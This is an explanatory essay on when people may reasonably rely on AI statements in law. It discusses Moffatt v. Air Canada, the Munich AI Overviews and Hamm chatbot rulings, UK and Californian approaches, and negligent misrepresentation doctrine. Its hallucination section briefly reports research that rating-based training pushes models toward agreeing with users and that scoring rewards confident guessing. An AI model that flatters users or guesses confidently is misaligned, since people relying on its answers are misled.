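# When it is reasonable to rely on what an AI system says, in law and ethics

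## What reliance on a statement is and why courts judge it

Reliance means acting, or declining to act, because one believes a statement. Examples are a patient who stops taking a drug because of what a doctor said and a buyer who pays for a house because of a surveyor's letter. If the statement is false and the believer loses money or health, a court may have to decide whether the believer or whoever made the statement should bear the loss. Judges in England, the United States and Canada have been developing rules for such cases since long before computers existed. People now act on answers from AI systems in much the same way, and courts have begun to consider how far the old rules apply to those answers.

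The best-known decision concerns a discount on two plane tickets. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced "bereavement" fares after a death in the immediate family, and Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about them. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel at once, "or have already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept such requests after the journey. Moffatt bought an outward ticket for C$794.98 and a return for C$845.38, applied for the discount on 17 November, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used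 "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline still refused to pay.

Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the dispute on written evidence for the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, a chatbot included. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called the idea "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline answers for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. A defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because Air Canada never produced the terms. The final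 order was for $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The two fares add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers worked from $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have come out ten dollars short.)

Lawyers have doubted that the ruling carries much weight. In a message to a private-law email list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. That seems fair, but Rivers did work through the claim in the same steps any common-law court would take.

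### The five elements of the claim

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, did not name a legal wrong. Rivers identified it as negligent misrepresentation (English lawyers also say negligent misstatement), the civil wrong of carelessly giving false information on which another person relies to their loss. Rivers took its five elements from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen (D.J.) v. Cognos Inc* (1993). In that case, a man said he had accepted a job only because of what the company told him at interview. Head office cut back the project within five months of his move, and he later lost the job. He won at trial, lost on appeal and won again in the Supreme Court.

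The claimant must first show that the speaker owed a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people. (The "speaker" is the person or company to whom the law attributes the statement, and the "listener" is the person who receives it and relies on it.) Rivers found in one sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty, because it was providing a service and Moffatt was its customer. Wong, writing in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel*, considers it an open question in England whether such a duty exists, and notes that Rivers cited no authority for the finding. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty towards people with whom the speaker has no dealings.

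The statement must also be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Air Canada had largely admitted this in its February email, and the chatbot's answer was still wrong even though an accurate page was one click away.

The statement must be false, and the speaker must also have failed to take reasonable care, because a careful speaker can still be mistaken. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, although the airline had told him nothing about what kind of program the chatbot was. In effect, he inferred carelessness from a wrong answer and the company's silence. A better-prepared defendant would bring test records. *Moffatt* leaves open whether proof that a company had followed established standards would defeat the claim, a question the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman raises in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*.

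Reliance comes next. Whether Moffatt acted on the chatbot's answer is a question of fact, and whether it was reasonable to do so is a judgment about that fact. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, and found this consistent with Moffatt's looking into the fares beforehand and pressing for the refund afterwards. Rivers also held that it was reasonable to act on the answer, since Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not.

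The last element is loss. Rivers said that damages aim to restore claimants to the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. Read strictly, his own finding implies that Moffatt would have stayed at home and bought no ticket. Rivers instead took the flights' market value to be $380 each before taxes and charges, a figure an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt by telephone, and awarded the difference between that value and what Moffatt had paid. The award was close to what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true. The gap between these two measures is unlikely to trouble anyone in a claim for $650, but in a larger case it could be most of the money.

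### Why reliance is part of the claim at all

If a careless false statement caused a loss, why should a court care what the listener was thinking?

Courts judge reliance partly because it connects the statement to the loss. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.*, a US Supreme Court ruling on whether investors could sue as a group, Roberts (2014) described reliance as this connection and wrote that investors can prove it directly by showing that they knew of the company's statement and traded because of it. Without this requirement, a company that published one false statement could owe damages to every investor who later lost money.

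*The Place of Reliance in Fraud*, by Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky, argues that reliance involves more than causation. Its best example is *Rosen v. Spanierman*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in 1990. An art dealer allegedly lied to a couple about who had painted a picture, and the wife's mother paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. The lie cost the mother money, but the court upheld the dismissal of her fraud claim because there was no evidence that the lie had misled her; she paid because her family asked her to. On this account, fraud law protects a person's interest in making decisions free of other people's misinformation, and nobody had interfered with the mother's decision in that way. The paper confines its argument to fraud and expressly leaves negligent misrepresentation aside, but the argument fits *Moffatt* well enough, since Moffatt's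 complaint was about a choice made on bad information.

A listener who relies on a statement also bears some of the responsibility. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a careless speaker is liable only for losses from "justifiable" reliance, and a listener who was negligent in relying cannot recover. American states disagree about the second rule. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island rejected it in *Estate of Braswell v. People's Cr. Union* (Fay, 1992). A couple had taken about ten loans from their credit union, and each time staff told them that insurance covered the loan. For the last loan, an officer gave them a "Certificate of Insurance", which neither of them read. Under its terms, the husband, who had retired, did not qualify. He died, the insurer refused to pay, and a jury awarded his estate the outstanding $7,686. The court refused to reduce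 the award for the couple's failure to read the certificate, but acknowledged that most states would take a listener's carelessness into account.

In England, courts can reduce a listener's damages if the listener was careless. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose views on English law do not bind the courts. In the Taskforce's example, a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists would probably recover less.

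A listener can also lose the whole case. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a Scottish case, a borrower's solicitor emailed a lender and mistakenly asked it to give up its security over two properties too many. The lender agreed without checking its own file and lost almost £370,000, according to Legal Futures' *Borrower's solicitor not liable for bank's loss*. The UK Supreme Court held that a solicitor takes on responsibility towards the opposing party only if that party could reasonably rely on what the solicitor said, and that the lender could not reasonably rely on the email.

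In all three disputes the truth was available to the listener, whether behind a link, on a certificate or in a filing system. The disputes seem to differ in who the listener was and who made the statement. The bank was a commercial lender dealing with the other side's lawyer about its own loan. Moffatt and the Braswells were customers asking a business about its own product.

Courts also judge reliance in other branches of law, and the standard differs in each. In fraud, Gergen (2018) complains in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* that American courts now let a liar escape by showing that a reasonable person would not have fallen for the lie, whereas in England foolish reliance is no defence. Under American consumer protection statutes, the deceptive act is usually enough to establish the wrong, and Goldberg and colleagues think courts may have reason to drop the reliance requirement altogether.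 An American taxpayer who underpaid on bad advice can avoid a penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, which depends partly on whether the adviser was competent and had the full facts. Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe to be within the expert's competence. Reliance is easiest to establish for buyers of widely traded shares. Roberts explains that a court may presume they relied on a company's public misstatements simply because they bought at the market price, though the company can rebut the presumption.

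### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

The decision in *Moffatt* did not depend on how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have been the kind of system people now think of as AI. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available, although Ars Technica reported that the airline's chief information officer had earlier called it an AI "experiment". The tribunal did not have to answer Sookman's question of whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system's advice when you know that such systems can be unreliable. Answering that question requires some understanding of why they can be unreliable.

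Today's chatbots run on language models, which Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes as probabilistic text predictors. Software cuts the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that the real next token becomes more probable. Further training, partly on human ratings, turns the predictor into something that answers questions. Many current systems can also search the web or a company's documents, but they still generate the answer one token at a time.

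Models learn grammar and a confident tone thoroughly because both recur in millions of training sentences, but a particular refund rule may appear once or never. As a result, models can produce fluent, confident statements that are false or have no source, usually called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these to an ordinary kind of statistical error. A model that cannot reliably tell true statements from false ones on a subject will produce some false ones when it writes about that subject.

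Kalai and his co-authors blame testing for the fact that language models still guess when they are uncertain. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores gets a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. They want the dominant tests rescored so that models aren't penalized for admitting uncertainty.

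*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. The first is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more likely to agree with people. The second is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, although we can infer little from it about how often a model will get a fare rule wrong. The same review also notes that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

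The form an AI system's errors take matters to a listener as much as their frequency. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that included impossible tasks and things that do not exist. Of the resulting hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications, and those from the largest models included details such as version numbers or a quotation from a vendor's manual. Errors in medical answers can be harder to notice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinated entries, of which 42.4% gave a wrong numerical threshold, 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10.2% invented an attribution. Checking was also hard, since of 606 flags, 284 marked real hallucinations and 235 were the verifier's own mistakes.

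Newer models still had this problem in the spring of 2026. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages named by five models did not exist, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. Stronger models have appeared since. But a human adviser who doesn't know enough to answer often hesitates or becomes vague, which a listener can notice. A wrong dosage threshold in a well-written paragraph gives no such signal, so it is hard to say that the error was obvious.

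### From the model to the courtroom

Two companies usually stand between the model and the listener. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers a system to its own customers or users, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. Sometimes one company does both. Lucia Dorian, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, expects courts to place the risk on the deployer at first, particularly when the other party is a consumer. She thinks matters will get more complicated where one company develops the tool and others use it. The UK Taskforce similarly concludes, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), that a business cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee.

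A judge considering a false AI answer must first decide whose statement it was, because an AI system is not a legal person and nobody can sue it. The judge can then ask whether that speaker owed the listener a duty of care, and next whether the listener was entitled to rely on the answer, given what they knew and could easily have checked. Warnings complicate both questions. Rivers had no notice about the chatbot's accuracy to consider, but many chatbots now display one next to the text box, and a court must decide what difference it made. Finally, the court must decide who pays and how much of the loss a careless listener bears.

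## Deciding whose statement it is

English law gives an AI system no legal personality, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. If Rivers had accepted that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for itself, Moffatt would have had no valid claim against anyone. A judge therefore has to treat the system's output as the statement of a particular person or company.

Two familiar legal doctrines, vicarious liability and agency, do not fit statements made by an AI system. Vicarious liability usually makes an employer answer for wrongs its employees commit at work, but the wrongdoer must be a person, as Slaughter and May explain in *New statement on liability for AI harms*. A company can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Under the law of agency, one person acts for another, and a program cannot meet the requirements for being an agent. According to Thomson Snell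 & Passmore's *AI and agency law* (2025), an agent must agree to the role, have the legal capacity to perform it and owe duties to the person it acts for.

### How output becomes someone's statement

A business holds a system out as speaking for it when it leads people to believe that the system does so, for instance by putting a chatbot under its own logo and inviting customers to ask about deliveries. This is true even if nobody at the business knows what the chatbot told a particular customer. Adoption, by contrast, concerns a particular statement. A manager who reads an AI-written letter, signs it and posts it has adopted its contents, much as a minister who reads out a speechwriter's text has given the speech.

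Apparent authority is an older doctrine that works similarly. It binds a business to the acts of someone who had no permission to act for it, if the business gave outsiders the impression that they did. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one director act as managing director without ever appointing him. He hired architects, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay them. The impression has to come from the business, so a stranger who merely claims to speak for a company does not bind it.

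A program cannot be an agent, so apparent authority does not strictly apply to chatbots, but its reasoning and its limit carry over. A customer can reasonably believe that the assistant on a shop's returns page gives the shop's returns policy. If the same assistant writes that the manager has authorised it to give away a sofa, that statement is no evidence that it has the authority. The doctrine matters most for promises and contracts, where courts may be slower to find a company bound. A first-instance court in Hangzhou, China, held that a chatbot's promise did not bind its provider.

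A court can also attribute a statement to whoever controlled the system, a test that depends less on appearances. The court asks who set the system up, who chose the material it draws on and who could have changed its answers. Two German courts relied on control in May 2026, and in both cases the defendant had argued that the words were not its own.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

AI Overviews are short answers that a language model composes from web pages and Google displays with its search results. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's own autocomplete had suggested. According to the overview, which began with "Yes", the shop was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, kept demanding money after they had paid, and often changed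 its name to make itself harder to trace. In a search six days later, the overview added that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls.

Both overviews linked the publisher to two other companies, and the publisher produced a sworn statement that it had no connection with either. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

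The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced much the same text. The overviews eventually changed, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

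The Munich Regional Court granted the publisher and a subsidiary an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the theory of liability far from ordinary. German courts had until then been fairly protective of search engines. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled that an operator is generally responsible for autocomplete suggestions only once it knows of a possible violation. In 2018 it held that a search engine need not check the pages it finds, and must act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. But an operator loses this protection for content that it has made its own, and Google's case depended on persuading the judges that it had not done this.

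PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out in English the judges' grounds for treating the overviews as Google's own words. One ground was that the overview answered the question with a "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings and finished with advice, an arrangement that none of the linked pages had. The judges also reasoned that Google had to answer for the results because it had introduced the AI and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

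It mattered more to the judges that some of the claims appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies or accused it of switching between their names. Google could have discovered this by comparing the overview with those pages, without contacting anybody.

The remaining ground was that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages had never made these claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a person harmed by a false claim that takes work to disprove would have no remedy against anyone.

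This reasoning is strongest when the AI has invented something. If an overview instead repeats a lie from a linked page, the victim can at least sue whoever wrote the page. But the court's order also covered accusations that may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that Google had made those its own by rewording them. On that view, even an accurate paraphrase could be Google's statement, which is a large step for an interim ruling.

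Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the text is based on other people's pages and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users can check but held that this does not excuse the speaker, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside would correct it. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them. That seems right, and it is close to what Rivers told Air Canada about its linked page.

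The publisher had challenged ten claims, and the court banned eight. The judges refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt-collection agency, because using such an agency is not discreditable in itself. The publisher therefore had to show that the claim was false, and its sworn statement did not mention the point. The judges also refused to ban the claim that it sold subscriptions by dubious means and engaged in debt collection, because in their view neither overview contained those words and a reader might at most infer them. This looks like a slip, because the screenshot of the first overview in LG München I ends with almost exactly that phrase.

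Google must pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Deutsche Welle published *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

The judgment protects the people an AI system describes, but not listeners who relied on the description. The publisher sued over its own reputation, under a German right that requires no proof of carelessness, and did not have to show that any customer had believed the overview. It received an injunction but no damages.

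But the overview also told readers what to do, including not to pay unjustified demands. Suppose a customer had followed that advice, refused to pay a genuine bill and lost in court. That customer would need a different claim and would have to prove a duty of care, a careless act and reliance. The Munich reasoning would help only with the first step, showing that the words were Google's.

### Dr Rick and Dr Nick in Hamm

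The other German case concerned a much smaller system. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. The company's managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 the chatbot was asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment, though neither had completed any specialist training. In reply to two more questions, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

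A consumer association sued the company under the law against unfair competition. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, as the court of first instance, ruled for the association on every point. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

Aesthetify made roughly the same defence as Air Canada, with more technical detail. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind any answer. It also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's website texts, which contained no such error. The judges rejected this defence because the company had decided to run the chatbot and had set the limits within which it worked. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter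 for the German word for "specialist", which the judges took as proof that it had been in control all along. They compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which the Federal Court of Justice had treated in 2021 as the conduct of the business offering it.

The argument from the repair is weaker than it looks, because blocking one word after a complaint shows that the company could control a known error, but not that it could have prevented the next one, which nobody has noticed yet. The court's other argument was better. It held that even if the law required a failure of care, anyone considering cosmetic surgery will obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company could have made sure the chatbot answered that correctly before launching it. This reasoning covers predictable questions, but the judges left open what should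 happen when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question.

Aesthetify also said that visitors know chatbots make mistakes. The court knew of no general experience that supported this, and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more because machines seem less prone to error than humans.

The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. It also allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

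DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this decision, like *Moffatt*, as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. That is a fair reading on attribution. But Moffatt had lost money by relying on an answer, whereas the association in Hamm didn't need a patient to come forward and only had to show that the answers could mislead an average consumer into a decision.

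### The English view

Enyo Law observes that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The nearest thing to guidance is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. Six lawyers drafted it in consultation with a wider group of experts.

The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, but it may still carry weight. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), for example, a High Court judge adopted the Taskforce's analysis in holding that bitcoin is property. These citations are real, although Whittaker is not neutral about the quality of the work because he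 belonged to the expert group.

The Taskforce starts with what the business has led people to believe. As Slaughter and May summarise it, a person could be liable if they hold a chatbot out as communicating on their behalf, or represent, openly or by implication, that its statements are true. A business that puts a chatbot on its website may imply that it has authorised the information there. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf. Depending on the facts, a person can also be liable for adopting a statement after an AI system has produced it.

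Someone who passes on AI-generated output as such, with no knowledge or belief about whether it is right, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy, because they have asserted only that the AI produced it. If a colleague writes "the chatbot gives the deadline as 4 May", the statement is about the chatbot's output, and it is true even if the deadline is 1 May.

Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* advises organisations to tell users that a chatbot is AI, that it may be wrong and that its views are not the organisation's. This advice is a little optimistic for a business's own website. If a shop installs a chatbot to explain its returns policy, then adds that the answers do not represent the shop, it gives customers conflicting messages.

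Attributing a statement to a defendant does not establish that the defendant was careless either. The Taskforce suggests that a court should look for careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. An English court hearing a case like *Moffatt* might therefore spend much more time on the test records than on whose statement it was.

An English court might well reach the Munich result on different grounds. Liability for defamation depends on who published the words, and the Taskforce thinks such liability could arise when a business uses AI to publish statements to the public.

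### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has barred the autonomy argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author, Maggy Krell, had in mind cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm" (her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), but the wording covers harm of any kind.

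The prohibition is narrow, or "narrow but targeted", as the law firm Baker Botts puts it. State Senate amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain, according to the California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis. Under the California Civil Code (2025), defendants keep every other affirmative defence and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

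So a company in California could not repeat Aesthetify's main argument, that its chatbot acted on its own. It could still argue that no careful company would have foreseen the false answer, and a competent lawyer will use many of the same facts to support that argument. Judges will have to distinguish banned arguments about autonomy from permitted ones about foreseeability.

The section also does not determine who made a statement. It stops a defendant from blaming the machine, but a listener who sues for negligent misrepresentation must still prove that the defendant made the statement, along with the other elements of the claim. The section does not rank the responsibility of developers, modifiers and users either, so if all three are defendants, they can still blame one another.

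### A shop, an assistant and a friend

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a sofa within 60 days, when the limit is 14. The statement is the shop's on every approach, even though another company built the model. The shop put the chatbot on its own site to answer such questions, a customer would naturally take the answer as the shop's, and the shop could have changed what the chatbot was told about returns. The result is less certain if the customer asks the same chatbot how much ibuprofen to take with her blood-pressure tablets. No reasonable customer thinks that a furniture shop has authorised anyone to give medical advice. But the shop still controls the system, so the answer might be the shop's under the Hamm reasoning, at least if the shop should have foreseen such questions.

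The case of a general assistant that a developer offers directly to the public is harder. Suppose the assistant tells a tenant in London that she may stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. She stops, and the landlord evicts her. Holding out is difficult to show, because few users think the assistant's answer about a boiler is the company's own view. The developer did not adopt the answer either, because nobody there read it. Her best argument under the Taskforce's approach is that the developer implied its assistant's answers were accurate. Advertising that presents the assistant as a source of legal information would strengthen that argument, while a notice beside the text box would weaken it.

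The Munich reasoning would make it much easier for her to attribute the answer to the developer, because the assistant composed it in its own words, perhaps with no source, and if the statement is not the developer's then it is nobody's. But her case differs from the Munich one. The judges there relied partly on the absence of any hint that the overview might be wrong, and a user who has spent twenty minutes arguing with an assistant has influenced its answer more than someone who typed a company's name into a search box. The same answer could plausibly count as the developer's statement in Munich and as nobody's in London. If a tenants' charity put the same model on its own website under its own name, the statement would be the charity's, as in the shop's case.

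Now suppose the tenant never used the assistant, and a friend copied its answer into a message to her. If the friend wrote "this is what the chatbot says", the Taskforce's point about passing on output applies, and the friend is probably not responsible for its accuracy. If the friend pasted the text without a label, the tenant would take it as the friend's own advice, and so would a court. A label does not help much if the friend adds "I checked, and it's right", because the friend has then adopted the answer. Editing can have a similar effect. If the assistant had written "you may be able to withhold rent, but speak to a housing adviser first" and the friend forwarded only the first half and dropped "may", the tenant received a claim that the assistant never made, and by the logic of the Munich judgment it is the friend's own statement.

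The label would also protect the friend less if the message had accused the landlord of fraud, because English defamation law generally treats a person who repeats an accusation as if they had made it themselves.

Even if the developer is the speaker of the original answer, it gave that answer to the friend and has never dealt with the tenant. Whether it owed the tenant a duty of care is a separate question, and courts have long been cautious about recognizing such a duty.

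## Deciding whether the speaker owed this listener care

Drivers must take care towards anyone they might foreseeably hit, so if one of the developer's vans had run the tenant over, it would not matter that the developer and the tenant had never dealt with each other. Judges are much more reluctant to require care in what people say, especially when a false statement has cost the listener only money.

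The law limits liability for careless words more than for careless acts, mainly because words can spread. A careless driver can hit only people on the road, but a careless statement can pass between readers for years, and each can lose a different sum by believing it. Lord Pearce wrote in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, an English case about a bank reference, that "words are more volatile than deeds." Listeners can also protect themselves in ways that pedestrians can't, by checking a statement or paying someone for advice. And if any stranger could sue over a careless statement, people might stop volunteering information, most of which is true and useful.

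### Beans and rubber

Two judgments by Benjamin Cardozo for New York's highest court address when a speaker owes a listener care. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a merchant sold beans and hired public weighers to certify the weight. The weighers gave one copy of the certificate to the merchant and another to the buyers, who paid according to it. The beans weighed less than certified, so the buyers overpaid by $1,261.26. The buyers had no contract with the weighers, but Cardozo held the weighers liable because they knew that the buyers' use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction".

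*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) concerned an accounting firm that certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 signed copies. The accountants knew that the importer would show these to lenders, but not which ones. The balance sheet showed that the company was worth more than $1 million, but it was insolvent, and much of the money supposedly owed to it was fictitious. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate when it lent to the importer, and lost its money when the importer collapsed. Cardozo's court rejected the negligence claim but allowed a new trial on a fraud claim. He wrote that if the negligence claim were allowed, one blunder could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

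The weighers knew who would use their certificate and for which purchase, and they could not have owed much more than the price of 905 bags of beans. The accountants had no way to work out what a mistake might cost them. Foreseeability does not explain why the two cases came out differently, because the accountants could easily have foreseen that some lender would rely on them.

### The American and English tests

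Section 552(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts turns this into a rule with two limits. The listener must be the person, or one of a limited group, whom the speaker intends to guide or knows the recipient of the information intends to guide. The loss must come from a transaction the speaker intended to influence, or knew the recipient intended to influence, or from a substantially similar one. The speaker need not know the listener's name. An accountant who knows that a client wants a bank loan can be liable to whichever bank lends the money, but not to someone who sees the same accounts and buys the client's shares. Not every state follows section 552, and New York still requires some conduct that links the accountant to the listener.

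Under this rule, the tenant's position depends partly on what her friend typed. If the friend asked whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken boiler, nothing suggested that anyone else would use the answer. But if the friend wrote "my neighbour wants to know whether she can stop paying", the answer was arguably for the tenant.

Section 552 leaves a gap for ordinary users because it covers information that guides people "in their business transactions". A household's rent may not count as business, and a patient's decision about a drug certainly doesn't. Section 311 of the same Restatement is broader for physical injury. Under it, a speaker who carelessly gives false information can be liable to anyone who reasonably acts on it and gets hurt, and even to bystanders the speaker should have expected to be put in danger. An American listener physically injured by a false answer therefore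 usually starts from a better legal position than one who has lost money.

English judges reached a similar result by asking whether the speaker had assumed responsibility. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so the agency's bank asked the client's bank. The client's bank answered that the client was good for its ordinary business. The client then collapsed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, held that someone with special skill who takes on the task of answering can owe a duty of care even without a contract or fee. The client's bank still won, because it had marked its reply "without responsibility".

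*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited when a speaker owes a listener a duty of care. Caparo bought shares in an electronics company after reading its audited accounts, took the company over, and then alleged that the reported profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because company law requires an audit so that shareholders can supervise the directors, not to help anybody decide which shares to buy. Lord Oliver listed the facts that had normally established a duty in earlier cases. The adviser knows, or can infer, what the listener wants the advice for. The adviser also knows that the advice will reach this listener, individually or as one of an identifiable class, and that the listener will probably act on it without asking anybody else. The listener then does act on it and suffers a loss as a result.

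Moffatt's exchange with Air Canada's chatbot fits Lord Oliver's list well. A customer who asks an airline about bereavement fares is obviously deciding whether to buy a ticket. Rivers was therefore probably right to find a duty, and an English or American judge could reach the same result under existing law. The furniture shop whose chatbot recommends an ibuprofen dose is harder to hold liable, even if the statement counts as the shop's, because the shop offers the chatbot to help people buy furniture.

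Wong thinks English law already points towards a duty of care for a company that markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", and relies on two 2021 UK Supreme Court decisions, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* and *Khan v Meadows*. These set out six questions for negligence claims, and Wong expects the most difficulty with the one about which risks the duty covers. The answer would depend heavily on what the company had said its chatbot could do. A company that calls its chatbot an intelligent assistant might be promising roughly the service of a human secretary. Wong does not think everything the chatbot says should widen the duty, since users can trick these systems into producing almost anything.

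This helps more with deciding how far a duty extends than with deciding whether one exists. In both decisions the defendant already owed the claimant a duty, as an accountant advising a client and a doctor treating a patient, and the parties disagreed about its scope. Neither case involved a stranger using a free chatbot. The comparison with a secretary is also limited, because few people would ask a secretary whether they should go to hospital for chest pain.

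### A mushroom guide and a flight chart

Information that a company publishes to everyone raises the problem of *Ultramares* in an extreme form. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people in California had bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and consulted it before picking and eating wild mushrooms. They became severely ill, and both needed liver transplants. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment for the publisher that had been reached without a trial. It held that product liability law, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless, does not cover the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The judges added that if they had been tempted to create such a duty, "the gentle tug of the First Amendment", which protects free speech, would have reminded them of its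 drawbacks.

Courts had treated pilots' charts the opposite way. Jeppesen, a company that turns government data into charts for landing by instruments, lost a series of cases in the 1980s in which judges treated its charts as products and the company as their manufacturer. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), every number on the chart was correct, but its two drawings of the approach to Las Vegas used different scales while appearing to use the same one. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the chart showed a landing aid that the airport did not have. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable even though it had accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

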